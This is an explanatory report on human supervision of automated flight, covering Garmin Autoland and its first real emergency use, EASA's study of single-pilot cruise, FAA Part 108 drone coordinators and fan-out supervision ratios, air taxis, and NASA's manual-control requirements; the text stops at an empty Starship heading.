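The Air Current reports that the crash of a Learjet in South Dakota in 1999 inspired Garmin's automatic landing system, Autoland. The cabin had lost pressure, and the pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours. All six people on board died, including the golfer Payne Stewart. Garmin achieved its first fully automatic landing in 2016 and certified Autoland in 2020. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had it, from piston aircraft to twin-engine jets (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

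Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a button in the cockpit. It can also start by itself in these situations:

- *Erratic flying.* Software nudges the controls when the aircraft gets too fast, too slow or too steeply banked. If the pilot keeps fighting it, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot then leaves the autopilot on, Autoland starts, as AOPA's *Hands Off* explains.
- *Loss of cabin pressure.* In a King Air, a twin-engine turboprop, flying above 20,000 feet, the autopilot turns 90 degrees left and descends to 15,000 feet. If the crew do nothing for a minute after the aircraft levels off, Autoland starts.
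- *Inactivity.* If nobody touches a Garmin control in a King Air for 20 minutes, a message appears. If the crew ignore it and the chime that follows, Autoland starts 90 seconds after the first message.

The King Air figures come from King Air Magazine (2023), and other models may differ.

Autoland first holds the wings level, or climbs if there is high ground nearby, while it selects an airport. According to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, the system selects only from airports with a published satellite-navigation approach, gives priority to those with a control tower, and accounts for weather, wind and runway length. It broadcasts a Mayday on the emergency frequency and on the last frequency the pilot selected, then waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft. A second message reports "pilot incapacitation" and gives the aircraft's position, the chosen runway and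 the minutes until landing.

If the aircraft is too high or too fast, it circles in a holding pattern. Autoland lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, and brakes along the centreline. On a King Air, it shuts down the engines once the aircraft has slowed below 5 knots. The aircraft stays on the runway, and the radio messages continue so that nobody else lands there. Meanwhile, the cockpit screens show passengers what will happen next and let them talk to controllers.

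A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the autopilot key or the disconnect button on the controls. The screen then shows passengers how to restart it in case someone pressed the button by accident, according to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*. A capable pilot is therefore on the loop. If the only pilot is unconscious, the passengers can still cancel the landing, but they can't land the aircraft better themselves.

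Autoland cannot detect other aircraft, follow a controller's instructions, or break off a bad approach and try again. If it loses the satellite signal, it flies straight ahead until the signal returns. It also does not check whether runways are closed. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland System* (2020), a notice to controllers, warned them about this and said that their calls might go unanswered. Few people would accept these limits in everyday flying, but when nobody on board can fly the aircraft, the alternative is usually a crash.

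### The King Air over Colorado

Autoland first landed an aircraft in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, for its next job. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said that the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once and that the emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed safely at about 2:20 p.m.

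Autoland broadcast that the pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes the operator, which denied this and said both pilots were fit and had decided to leave the system engaged while they monitored it, ready to take over. They were in cloud and ice above mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure.

Other evidence supports the operator's account. A pilot who had just taken off nearby heard a crew member, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that the local fire department said neither man needed treatment. But the operator had an interest in defending its crew, and its statement is the only detailed account of what they were thinking. The FAA said it was investigating.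 The NTSB said it was still deciding whether the event met its criteria for an investigation, according to a news report reproduced in *La prima volta dell'Autoland*.

The pilots apparently chose to let Autoland continue but did not choose to start it. If their aircraft followed the sequence that King Air Magazine describes, they also had a minute after the descent when any action would have stopped Autoland from starting. The operator did not say in its statement whether they let that minute pass on purpose or were too busy to notice.

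The crew also had trouble talking to controllers. Another pilot in the area recorded a crew member saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and someone else explained that they would have to cancel Autoland to change it. The tower controller described the aircraft as having no radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The FAA reported that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. Autoland may have been part of the reason.

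### Authority without enough information

The King Air's FAA-approved flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. Buffalo River instead relied on the rule that lets the pilot in command break any other rule as far as an emergency requires. The FAA told The Air Current that partly incapacitated pilots may use Autoland and that pilots may not use it "unless there is an emergency", which is a looser condition than the manual's. The crew therefore probably had the legal authority to leave Autoland on.

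It is harder to say whether that was the safer choice. Automatic landing systems on airliners have two or three sets of autopilots, radar altimeters and navigation equipment, in case one fails. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that requiring the reliability expected of airliners would have kept Autoland out of many small aircraft. Garmin argued for less demanding standards because a flight that has lost its pilots will probably crash without Autoland, and regulators largely agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would specify which requirements had been relaxed.

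Suppose, with invented numbers, that Autoland fails in one landing in 100. If the pilots are unconscious and would otherwise certainly crash, it saves 99 flights in 100. Fit pilots who would crash in only one such emergency in 1,000 are ten times as likely to crash if they hand over to Autoland and catch none of its failures. They would have to catch nine in ten to bring the risk back to one in 1,000. The Colorado crew, in ice and cloud with a fault they did not understand, may have put their own chances of landing safely much lower than 999 in 1,000. They could presumably also have cancelled Autoland and gone back to the ordinary autopilot rather than flying by hand.

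A crew has to know how a system behaves to catch its failures. The manual supplement describes Autoland only in outline and does not mention that it cannot abandon a landing and go around. The Air Current found it unclear whether any operator had formal training or procedures for pilots who supervise it. Like the first 737 MAX crews, the King Air pilots were monitoring automation whose manual left out something they might have needed, although the King Air pilots could turn Autoland off with a single press.

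Autoland also controlled either everything or nothing, so the pilots could not let it fly while they chose the radio frequency or the runway. Garmin had designed it for incapacitated pilots and had given less thought to what a conscious pilot would want. Yet The Air Current argues that if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots for using it. Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event, and the FAA said it might update training and procedures.

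### The case for one pilot in the cruise

European rules require two pilots on every passenger jet. On long flights, airlines add more so the crew can take turns resting. Under *extended minimum-crew operations*, one pilot would fly alone during parts of the cruise while the other slept, so a long-haul flight could carry fewer pilots. Flying the whole trip with one pilot would be a later step.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) report *Introduction of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)* summarises the industry's argument that automation has made aircraft more resilient and supports pilots better in their tasks. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes safeguards that manufacturers also propose. A solo segment could begin only if the autopilot was on, the aircraft had no significant faults and no bad weather was expected.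 The aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, and the lone pilot would wake the other if the work became too much.

Airlines already have a precedent in *controlled rest*, in which one pilot naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposed solo segments would last 120 to 150 minutes, with the other pilot away from the controls, probably in a separate rest area.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, objects that the concept would extend flying-hour limits by lengthening in-flight rest, and that the industry intends it as a step towards single-pilot airliners. ECA wants manufacturers to use technology to support pilots instead of replacing them, according to ACA's *Reduced crew ops concepts (eMCO/SiPO)*. Unions aim to protect pilots' jobs as well as passengers, so their warnings needed independent testing.

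### What the European study found

EASA commissioned that testing from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The researchers asked whether one pilot in the cruise could be as safe as two. They reviewed earlier studies, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two sets of simulator experiments. One set, in an A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and waking, and the other, in an A350 simulator, examined faults and emergencies while one pilot was alone at the controls.

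Pilots now watch each other for signs of incapacitation. In a 1971 study cited by Rutten et al., colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes, and a minute and a half on average, to notice a pilot's simulated subtle incapacitation. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation. Eye-tracking cameras can measure drowsiness, but sunglasses and changing light may defeat them. A system could ask for a response at intervals, as some trains do, but pilots often have no reason to touch anything during cruise, and frequent requests could interrupt other work.

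Cabin crew could also check on the pilot, perhaps every 15 minutes. If incapacitation began at a random moment, these checks would find it after seven and a half minutes on average, five times as long as a colleague took in the 1971 study. Cabin crew might also miss subtle confusion, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

In 80% of the crews in the A320 experiment, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo segment, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The pilots flying were bored throughout, although their workload was comfortable. These results fit earlier research on monitoring. A lone pilot also has no colleague to talk to or to notice if their eyes close.

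People think less clearly just after waking. Earlier studies found that this effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. The A320 experiment found no such effect on how crews handled an engine fire, even though the rested pilot had been awake for less than three minutes. That result favours the manufacturers, but few crews took part, and the pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews also said they found it hard to work as a team again after a solo segment was interrupted.

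A rule barring newly woken pilots from making decisions for a fixed time would reduce the risk from sleep inertia, but most participants in the A350 experiment had difficulty following such a rule. Several considered it unrealistic in an emergency, especially for a captain. People also judge their own recovery poorly, so letting pilots decide when they are ready is not a safe alternative.

A sudden loss of cabin pressure leaves even less time. At 35,000 feet, a person can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what was happening and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues were unsure whether this was feasible.

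One pilot in the A350 experiment, dealing alone with a medical emergency in the cabin, chose the wrong airport for a diversion. The crew corrected the mistake only after the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. One error doesn't show how often such mistakes would happen, but almost all the participants worried about having no second pilot to cross-check their decisions. With current technology, a computer could check some predictable tasks but not every decision. In this emergency, pilots who ended the solo segment early had less work to manage than those who waited, but the lone pilot also has to judge when to wake a colleague.

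The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for the whole segment in case of turbulence and could not stand up to stretch.

EASA concluded that the research could not sufficiently demonstrate that solo segments in current cockpits would be as safe as two-pilot flight. This does not mean that they would be dangerous. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of some planned systems, so the study could not assess how well those systems would compensate for the missing pilot. Pilots' unions said the outcome validated their concerns but was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

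EASA had already postponed its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). When the study ended in June 2025, the agency said it wanted manufacturers to develop a "smart cockpit" that monitors pilots and reduces their workload, and to prove its benefit on flights with two pilots before anyone considers removing one.

### Could an automatic landing replace the second pilot?

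In September 2026 EASA and the FAA approved Autoland on another aircraft, the PC-12 PRO, according to Ryan (2026), in *PC-12 PRO Autoland Gains FAA, EASA Approval*. EASA can consistently approve an automatic landing as a backup while refusing to accept automation in place of a pilot. For total incapacitation, the difference follows from a simple calculation:

$$\text{crash rate} = i \times u \times q$$

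Here $i$ is how often the pilot at the controls becomes incapacitated, $u$ is the chance that no other pilot takes over in time, and $q$ is the chance that the automatic landing fails. Without an automatic landing system, $q$ is 1. In an aircraft with only one pilot, $u$ is 1, and even an unreliable system reduces the crash rate if $q$ is below 1 and the system does not cause accidents by starting needlessly.

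An airliner that replaces an alert second pilot with a sleeping one starts from a higher $u$. To be as safe as before, it needs:

$$q \leq \frac{u_{\text{alert}}}{u_{\text{asleep}}}$$

Suppose that an alert colleague fails to take over once in 10,000 cases and a sleeping one once in 100. The automatic landing must then fail no more than once in 100 attempts. Engineers could probably build such a system, since airliners already land themselves in fog. But they would need about 300 consecutive successful landings in representative conditions to show with 95% confidence that it met this limit. Autoland's single recorded use in an emergency is far too little evidence.

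The calculation also assumes that $i$ stays the same, but a tired pilot flying alone may be more likely to fall asleep. It treats the failures as independent, although a loss of cabin pressure can disable both pilots together. In that case, the most useful part of Garmin's technology may be the automatic descent to an altitude where people can stay conscious longer. Manufacturers are expected to include a similar function in airliners that fly with one pilot in the cruise.

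An automatic landing does much less to address the unions' other objections. A drowsy pilot who touches a control now and then would keep resetting an inactivity timer like the King Air's. Even if the pilot stopped moving, that timer would take 21 and a half minutes to start a landing. Choosing the wrong airport would not trigger the timer's landing. A second pilot could notice the drowsiness, correct the choice or share the work long before the flight needed an emergency landing.

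A lone pilot also most needs help during a system fault, and the same fault may disable the automatic landing. Rutten and colleagues give the example of false satellite signals that show the aircraft in the wrong place without any warning. Autoland depends on satellite navigation, so it might follow the false position, whereas an alert second pilot would have a chance of noticing the error.

Designers would also have to decide who may cancel the landing. Rutten and colleagues want to prevent an incapacitated pilot from interfering with the controls, but Garmin lets any pilot cancel with one press of a button. A pilot confused by lack of oxygen could therefore cancel a landing that would have saved the aircraft. If designers removed the button, a fit crew like the one over Colorado could not take over when the automation made a mistake. To avoid both problems, the aircraft would have to reliably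 tell a confused pilot from a competent one. The study found that no single instrument could yet do this.

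## One supervisor for many drones or air taxis

Drone companies want one person on the ground to supervise many aircraft at once, partly because a pilot's wages could exceed what a small delivery earns. Part 107, the current US rules for small drones, is written for a remote pilot who flies one drone and keeps it in sight. An operator needs one waiver to fly out of sight and another to give a pilot several drones. Pilot Institute, a training company, describes a pipeline operator that has to manage 20 waivers for its inspections. The delivery companies Zipline and Wing already have remote pilots who each oversee several drones, under company-specific approvals.

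### A coordinator instead of a pilot

In August 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed Part 108, a general rule for drones that fly at low altitude beyond the operator's sight. It would cover delivery, farming, surveying and several other uses by drones of up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms). The FAA said in the preamble, quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), that the industry has come to rely on technology rather than human intervention, partly because a drone carries no responsible person who could take control.

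According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight"), the proposal divides the pilot's duties between two roles, neither of which requires a pilot certificate. An *operations supervisor* is responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation. *Flight coordinators* directly oversee the drones and intervene if necessary to keep them safe. Despite the titles, the coordinator supervises the aircraft in flight and is on the loop. A coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience with the model of drone, and could work at most 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week.

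Coordinators would give the drones high-level commands rather than fly them by hand. Each drone would keep itself stable, even after an equipment failure. The FAA calls this simplified user interaction.

Summaries of the proposal differ on whether every operation needs a coordinator. The FAA's fact sheet lists both an operations supervisor and a coordinator as required for operators that hold a certificate, the stricter of two kinds of approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments* describes the operations supervisor as mandatory and coordinators as designated "as needed". Some of the experts consulted for Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* found the draft's distinctions about oversight inconsistent. Because the operations supervisor does not deal with individual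 drones, an operation without a coordinator might have nobody on the loop.

Under the FAA's proposal, legal responsibility would move from the pilot to the company. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) calls this a corporate responsibility model. This makes sense for a fleet, because the company chooses the software, the training and the number of drones per person, and a coordinator with too many drones can do little about any of these. But a certificated pilot can refuse an unsafe flight and could lose their licence for flying it, while an employee without a licence may find it harder to refuse. The proposal also makes the operations supervisor the final authority over every aircraft, although the coordinator will usually know more about what a particular drone is doing.

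After the comment period, DLA Piper (2025) reported that industry groups and many operators objected to the loss of manual control, arguing that it removes a safety backup and would stop businesses that depend on skilled pilots from operating. DroneXL's *FAA Forgot Drone Pilot in Part 108* (2025) proposed another category for low-risk flights in which a certificated pilot flies by hand or uses simple pre-programmed routes.

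Their argument is strongest for someone who flies one drone, for example to inspect a bridge, because careful hand-flying may be most of the job. It is weaker for a coordinator with ten drones, who would have to fly one over a link with some delay while leaving the other nine unwatched. DroneXL's extra category would cover the person flying one drone without changing the rules for fleets.

The FAA's legal deadline for the final Part 108 rule is 7 December 2026, and it had not published the rule when AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* appeared. The White House office that reviews regulations had been considering the text since 10 July. President Trump had ordered a final rule by about February, but a government shutdown and a second round of comments delayed it.

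Nobody outside government can therefore be sure what has changed. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, said the published rule would be very close to what the public has already seen. The second round of comments covered right of way and the equipment aircraft use to broadcast their position. The FAA did not reopen the coordinator provisions, so they may well stay in the rule.

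### Fleet limits and supervision ratios

Part 108 would offer permits for lower-risk operations and certificates for the rest. The table shows the permit limits listed by DLA Piper. Population density categories run from 1 (remote or nearly empty land) to 5 (the centre of a major city).

| Operation | Most drones active at once | Heaviest drone | Densest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 100 | 55 lb | Category 3 |
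| Demonstration | 50 | 110 lb | Category 2 |
| Aerial surveying | 25 | 110 lb | Category 3 |
| Civic interest, such as disaster response | 25 | 110 lb | Category 3 |
| Agriculture | 10 | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |
| Training | 10 | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |
| Recreation | 1 | 55 lb | Category 3 |
| Flight test | No limit | 1,320 lb | Category 1 |

These numbers limit the company's fleet but not how many drones each person supervises. A delivery company with 100 drones in the air could stay under the cap by employing 20 coordinators to supervise five drones each, or five to supervise 20 each.

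Other provisions of the draft govern the ratio of drones to coordinators. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, summarises the draft as saying that no coordinator may have more drones than they can safely manage in normal and emergency conditions. According to Pilot Institute, the manufacturer would have to state the ratio in its manual. The FAA says it would evaluate each proposal to fly multiple drones individually.

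The manufacturer knows best how its automation behaves, but it can also sell more drones if each coordinator can supervise more of them. Manufacturers can get the human part of a safety case wrong, as Boeing did when it assumed that pilots would react to MCAS within seconds. The number of drones that a manufacturer says one coordinator can supervise is a similar assumption, and someone has to test it.

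### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers have a simple formula for the number of vehicles one person can handle, which they call *fan-out*:

$$N = \frac{t_{\text{alone}}}{t_{\text{intervene}}} + 1$$

Here $t_{\text{alone}}$ is how long a vehicle can operate before it needs attention, and $t_{\text{intervene}}$ is how long each intervention takes. After dealing with one vehicle, the supervisor can attend to others until the first needs help again. The fraction is the number of other vehicles the supervisor can deal with in that time, and the 1 is the first vehicle.

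If a delivery drone can fly for nine minutes without help and each intervention takes one minute, one supervisor can handle ten drones (9 ÷ 1 + 1). If the supervisor also needs 20 seconds to work out what each drone is doing before giving it a command, each intervention takes 80 seconds and the estimate falls to seven drones (540 ÷ 80 + 1 = 7.75, rounded down). A display that makes each drone's situation clear can raise the number of drones per supervisor as effectively as better automation.

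The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that the drones need help in perfect rotation, so the supervisor is always busy and no drone ever waits. Real requests bunch together. The next table uses a standard queueing model with the same averages of nine minutes and one minute, but both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions.

| Drones per supervisor | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait for help |
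|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 10 minutes |

When one supervisor handles ten drones, the number the formula allows, a drone waits two minutes on average before the supervisor begins to help. In the earlier example of a drone on a collision course, the total time available was 22 seconds. Even with five drones, the average wait would be longer than that. Waiting time should be added to the time needed to notice, understand and decide, and with several drones it can easily be the longest of these.

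A drone in a supervised fleet therefore has to handle urgent hazards by itself. Part 108 would require drones to detect and avoid other cooperating aircraft automatically. The coordinator can be on the loop for slower problems, such as a closed landing site or a battery draining too fast, but effectively out of the loop for a collision seconds away.

The formula is also misleading when the automation is very good, because it counts only the drones that request help. If a drone needed help once in ten hours and each intervention took two minutes, the estimate would be 301 drones. The supervisor might manage the resulting 30 or so requests an hour, but would also have to spot any drone that drifted off course while reporting normal status, among 300 others. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with other tasks missed many such failures on a panel of only four gauges.

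An operator could measure both times from its own flights. The FAA's fact sheet lists the records operators would have to keep, including the path and duration of each flight and the staff assigned to it, but not how often coordinators intervene or how long they take. Without those two figures, neither the operator nor the FAA could easily check whether a ratio that looked safe in testing was still safe in service.

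### When every drone needs help at once

The fan-out estimate fails when one event affects the whole fleet, because it assumes that most drones need no help while the supervisor attends to one. If a thunderstorm forces all ten drones to change route at once, $t_{\text{alone}}$ falls to zero and the estimate drops from ten drones to one.

How many drones the supervisor can still save depends on the time budget. If the storm reaches the drones in three minutes and each intervention takes one minute, the supervisor can redirect three drones, and the other seven get no help in time. A safe ratio therefore has to satisfy two limits:

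$$N \leq \min\left(\frac{t_{\text{alone}}}{t_{\text{intervene}}} + 1,\ \frac{T_{\text{shared}}}{t_{\text{intervene}}}\right)$$

$T_{\text{shared}}$ is the time budget for a hazard that affects every drone. In this example the first limit allows ten drones but the second allows only three.

Increasing the number of drones and coordinators at the same ratio does not help. A company with 100 drones and ten coordinators would redirect 30 drones in three minutes. No part of the fleet would be quieter, so the coordinators could not borrow colleagues from elsewhere. To redirect every drone individually in that time, the company would need 34 coordinators on duty, most of whom would have little to do on a calm day.

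If a supervisor can use one command to make every drone avoid an area or land, they intervene once instead of ten times. High-level commands suit this better than manual control. But the same command may be wrong for some of the drones. One may have too little battery to fly around the storm, and another may be above a busy road when ordered to land. The software has to handle these exceptions because the supervisor does not have time to look for them.

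Unlike bad weather, some failures that affect many drones at once may come without warning. Part 108 would let operators rely on automated data service providers, companies that help keep drones apart, and one provider could serve several operators. If its service failed, all their coordinators might need to act at the same time. A faulty software update could also give every drone in a fleet the same error at once. The FAA would require operators to report data service failures, which would help regulators learn from them but would not help the people dealing with them at the time.

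### Six drones to one operator in New York

*Final Report for Piloting Multiple, Simultaneous UAS BVLOS* (Ljungren, 2023), a study funded by the FAA, examines what an operation needs before one person can safely fly several drones out of sight. The consultancy Anzen Unmanned, where Ljungren worked, analysed security patrols by small multi-rotor drones made by Asylon. The researchers listed the operator's tasks and calculated from them that one person could handle at most six drones.

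They then tested that ratio, first in a simulator and then with real drones at Griffiss airport in New York State. The operators' displays showed the drones together on one page, with visual and audible alerts for a drone in trouble. To assess how the crews coped, the testers used a NASA workload questionnaire, trained observers, interviews, and audio and video recordings. Besides the events the testers had arranged, there was unplanned air traffic, which affected the operators' workload. Ljungren judged the work manageable and safe, and all the crew members completed their missions with six drones.

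The study is good evidence that six is possible with this equipment and this kind of mission, but weaker evidence about how safe the arrangement is, since a short series of successful tests cannot rule out rare failures. Asylon supplied the system and most of the operators, so many of the participants probably knew the system well. Safety pilots were also on site during the flight tests, an expense a delivery company would want to avoid.

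Ljungren calls the automation "human-in-the-loop" because the crew can take control at any time. But the drones fly by themselves until someone steps in, so the operators were on the loop. This affects how to read the result, because six drones that each wait for approval would need far more of an operator's time than six that carry on alone.

The ratio of six applies to one combination of drone, display, mission and crew. It would be different with a faster drone, a more crowded sky or a worse display. Anzen intended its criteria for operators with a good record of flying single drones out of sight, and planned to give them to standards bodies as a starting point for an industry standard. Those bodies may find the method of analysing tasks, then simulating, then flying more useful than the ratio itself.

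### What a drone does after losing its link

According to the fact sheet, operators would have to ensure adequate communications coverage and have procedures for losing contact. A drone that has lost contact cannot receive commands from its supervisor, so it has to carry out its part of those procedures without help.

A drone typically expects regular messages from its control station. If none arrives for a set time, it treats the link as lost and starts a response that people chose before the flight. Common responses include the following:

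- *Hold.* The drone hovers or circles while it waits for the link to return. This uses up battery.
- *Return.* It flies back to where it took off, which may take it through weather or traffic that it had already passed.
- *Continue.* It completes the planned flight. This is predictable, but the drone may arrive at a landing place that has become unsafe.
- *Land.* It comes down at the nearest suitable site, or directly below if it cannot reach one.

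A designer can combine these, for example by having the drone hold for 30 seconds and then return. The best choice can change during a flight. Returning makes sense a minute after takeoff, but a drone 200 metres from its destination is usually better off continuing.

How long a drone waits before responding to a lost link is also a compromise. If it responds after two seconds, it may abandon a delivery every time it passes behind a building. If it waits 15 seconds before treating the link as lost, and is flying at 20 metres a second, it travels 300 metres on its original plan while the supervisor cannot intervene.

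A network failure can cut off every drone in a fleet at once. If ten of them reach the same landing pad together and each occupies it for a minute, the last waits nine minutes in the air. If it carries a five-minute reserve, it will run out of power before it can land, even though its lost-link response would have worked for a single drone. Designers therefore have to plan for the fleet as well as for each drone, for example by giving the drones different landing sites or larger reserves.

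When the network recovers, ten drones reappear on the display, some holding, some returning and some already on the ground. The supervisor has to work out the state of all ten at once, the situation in which the fan-out estimate is least reliable.

### When the law calls an aircraft autonomous

The UN aviation agency ICAO and the European Union both use "autonomous" only for flights in which the pilot cannot intervene. ICAO's 2011 definition applies the term to aircraft, while the EU's 2019 regulation on drone operations applies it to operations, so under EU law the same drone could fly autonomously one day and under supervision the next.

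Remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft are also subject to different permissions. ICAO expected in 2011 that only remotely piloted aircraft could join the international aviation system in the foreseeable future, and it has written its international standards for them. A country can still authorise autonomous aircraft in its own airspace. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, a pilotless aircraft needs special permission to fly over another country.

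The EU bans autonomous operations in its "open" category, which covers low-risk drone flights that need no prior approval. It can allow them in the "specific" category, where the operator normally has to assess the risks and obtain an authorisation, and in the "certified" category, which resembles the system for crewed aircraft. European law therefore permits flights with no human in the loop if the authorities have examined them first.

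EU guidance does not count a flight as autonomous merely because the drone has lost its link. Otherwise, a radio failure could turn almost any drone into an illegal autonomous aircraft. The law therefore distinguishes flights by whether people planned to be able to intervene, even though a supervisor cannot intervene during a lost link any more than in an autonomous flight.

Neither definition requires an intervention to be fast enough. A coordinator with 100 drones and a "land" button can intervene in each of them, so none is autonomous under either definition, even if the coordinator would take an hour to reach the last one. A company could assign more drones to each supervisor until supervision became a formality, and the drones would still not legally count as autonomous. EU law does define a remote pilot as someone who can change an automatic drone's course "at any time", which is a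 stricter condition if regulators apply it to the whole fleet. Standards bodies have proposed automation scales that divide these arrangements more finely.

### Air taxis without a pilot on board

DLA Piper notes that Part 108 would not allow drones to carry people. Companies that want to fly passengers without a pilot need approval under the more demanding rules for passenger aircraft.

EHang, a Chinese manufacturer, was the first to do so. Its EH216-S has two seats, 16 propellers and no controls for the passengers. It follows a route that people planned beforehand, and staff at a ground control centre monitor the flight. China's aviation regulator certified the design in October 2023. In March 2025 it certified two companies to carry paying passengers, initially on low-altitude sightseeing flights.

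Sightseeing is a relatively easy use for such an aircraft because the flights are short and follow known routes, so the operator can check landing places and radio coverage in advance. The approval shows that one regulator will accept an aircraft with nobody on board who can fly it, but it offers little evidence on how many aircraft one person could supervise across a busy city.

Wisk, which Boeing owns, is developing a four-passenger air taxi for the American market. Ground staff, whom Wisk calls multi-vehicle supervisors, would each oversee several aircraft. They would not steer with a stick, so each aircraft has to fly the route and handle urgent faults itself. Wisk first flew its current model, the Generation 6, in December 2025. The aircraft still needs FAA certification before it can carry passengers.

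Both designs have a person on the loop for some functions, but neither relies on that person to fly the aircraft. The main difference is that EHang's regulator has already judged a working system, while Wisk still has to persuade the FAA that its supervisors can do what the company expects of them.

Passengers make the supervisor's job harder. A delivery drone with a fault can often land in an empty field, even if the parcel is lost, but an air taxi needs a place where people can get out safely. Someone may also fall ill or panic, and the supervisor may have to talk to them while the other aircraft keep flying. Each intervention therefore takes longer, so each supervisor has to oversee fewer aircraft.

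Suppose a landing site closes while several air taxis are heading for it, each with 20 minutes of power beyond what it needs to reach another site. The supervisor needs three minutes per aircraft to choose an alternative, clear it with air traffic control and reassure the passengers. One person can therefore redirect six aircraft in the time available (20 ÷ 3 = 6.7, rounded down). If a passenger's heart attack takes up ten of the 20 minutes, the supervisor can redirect only three of the other aircraft.

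## Manual control on crewed spacecraft

Passengers in EHang's air taxi have no controls, but NASA requires a spacecraft carrying its astronauts to let them fly it manually, even if it normally flies automatically. SpaceX is developing a version of its Starship spacecraft to land astronauts on the Moon. In March 2026, NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, reported that NASA and SpaceX disagreed on whether the landing design met this requirement.

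"Manual control" of a landing can mean that the crew flies the spacecraft by hand, that they choose a new landing site and let the automation fly there, or that they order an abort, which ends the landing and takes the spacecraft back up. A lander could offer any of these without the others, and past flights support some of them better than others.

### What NASA requires

NASA sets out its human-rating requirements in a directive, NPR 8705.2. In May 2026, NASA's list of directives still showed Version C as current, although its expiry date had passed in July 2025. NASA also copied the technical clauses, unchanged, into a separate standard (NASA, 2023) because it no longer allows technical requirements in directives.

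The main clause requires that the crew can "manually control the flight path and attitude of their spacecraft", where attitude means the direction it points. The clause has one exception, for the early part of a launch, up to about 100,000 feet. During this phase, a rocket that leaves its planned path may break up or overheat, so a pilot could only follow the same guidance as the computer. Notes to the clause also exclude cases with nothing to control, such as a capsule hanging under parachutes. Neither the clause nor the notes exempt landing on the Moon.

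A spacecraft's guidance chooses the path, and its flight control system fires the engines and thrusters to follow it. According to NASA, the most robust design lets the crew fly through an independent flight control system that bypasses failures in the automatic one. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass the guidance and command the normal flight control system directly, along any path that system can fly. If the crew can only pick from options that the guidance offers, NASA considers this "not a valid implementation of manual control".

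Manual control can still involve a computer. In NASA's example, a crew member probably could not individually work the valves that meter propellant to an engine, but could use a throttle that moves several of them together.

Test pilots use the Cooper-Harper scale to rate how an aircraft or spacecraft handles, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). NASA requires a rating of 3 or better for manual control, but may accept a worse one for a manoeuvre that is difficult in any vehicle, or after a failure. The crew also need displays, video, instruments or windows that show them enough to fly safely, and NASA expects this equipment to be tested in a cockpit.

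Another clause requires that the crew be able to override high-level automatic decisions, including an automatic abort, but only when the change to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event". A manufacturer could argue that a handover a few seconds before touchdown would cause a crash. However, the clause on flight path and attitude has no such condition, so this argument alone would not justify a lander without hand controls.

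A lunar lander must also be able to abort its descent "autonomously". NASA uses this word to mean "without help from Earth", so an abort that the crew fly by hand can count as autonomous. The goal is to make an abort possible throughout the descent, but each programme decides how much of it to cover.

The table applies these clauses to the three kinds of manual control.

| What the crew do | Their role in steering | How NASA's clauses treat it |
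|---|---|---|
| Fly by hand | In the loop | Required, with the exceptions above |
| Choose a new site for the automation | On the loop | Does not count as manual control by itself |
| Order an abort | On the loop | Covered by separate clauses on aborts and overrides |

NASA also requires automation. According to its software handbook, functions needed to keep the crew alive must work without the crew's intervention, and designers should consider that the crew may be absent or incapacitated. The spacecraft must also survive at least one accidental action by an operator, even after something else has failed, and manual controls give the crew more ways to make such a mistake.

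Manual control is worth having alongside automation because it is very difficult, as NASA accepts, to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously. Backup computers can share an error, as can the processors in a rocket's destruct system. A pilot is a different kind of backup, provided the manual controls work without the failed software.

### The dispute over Starship

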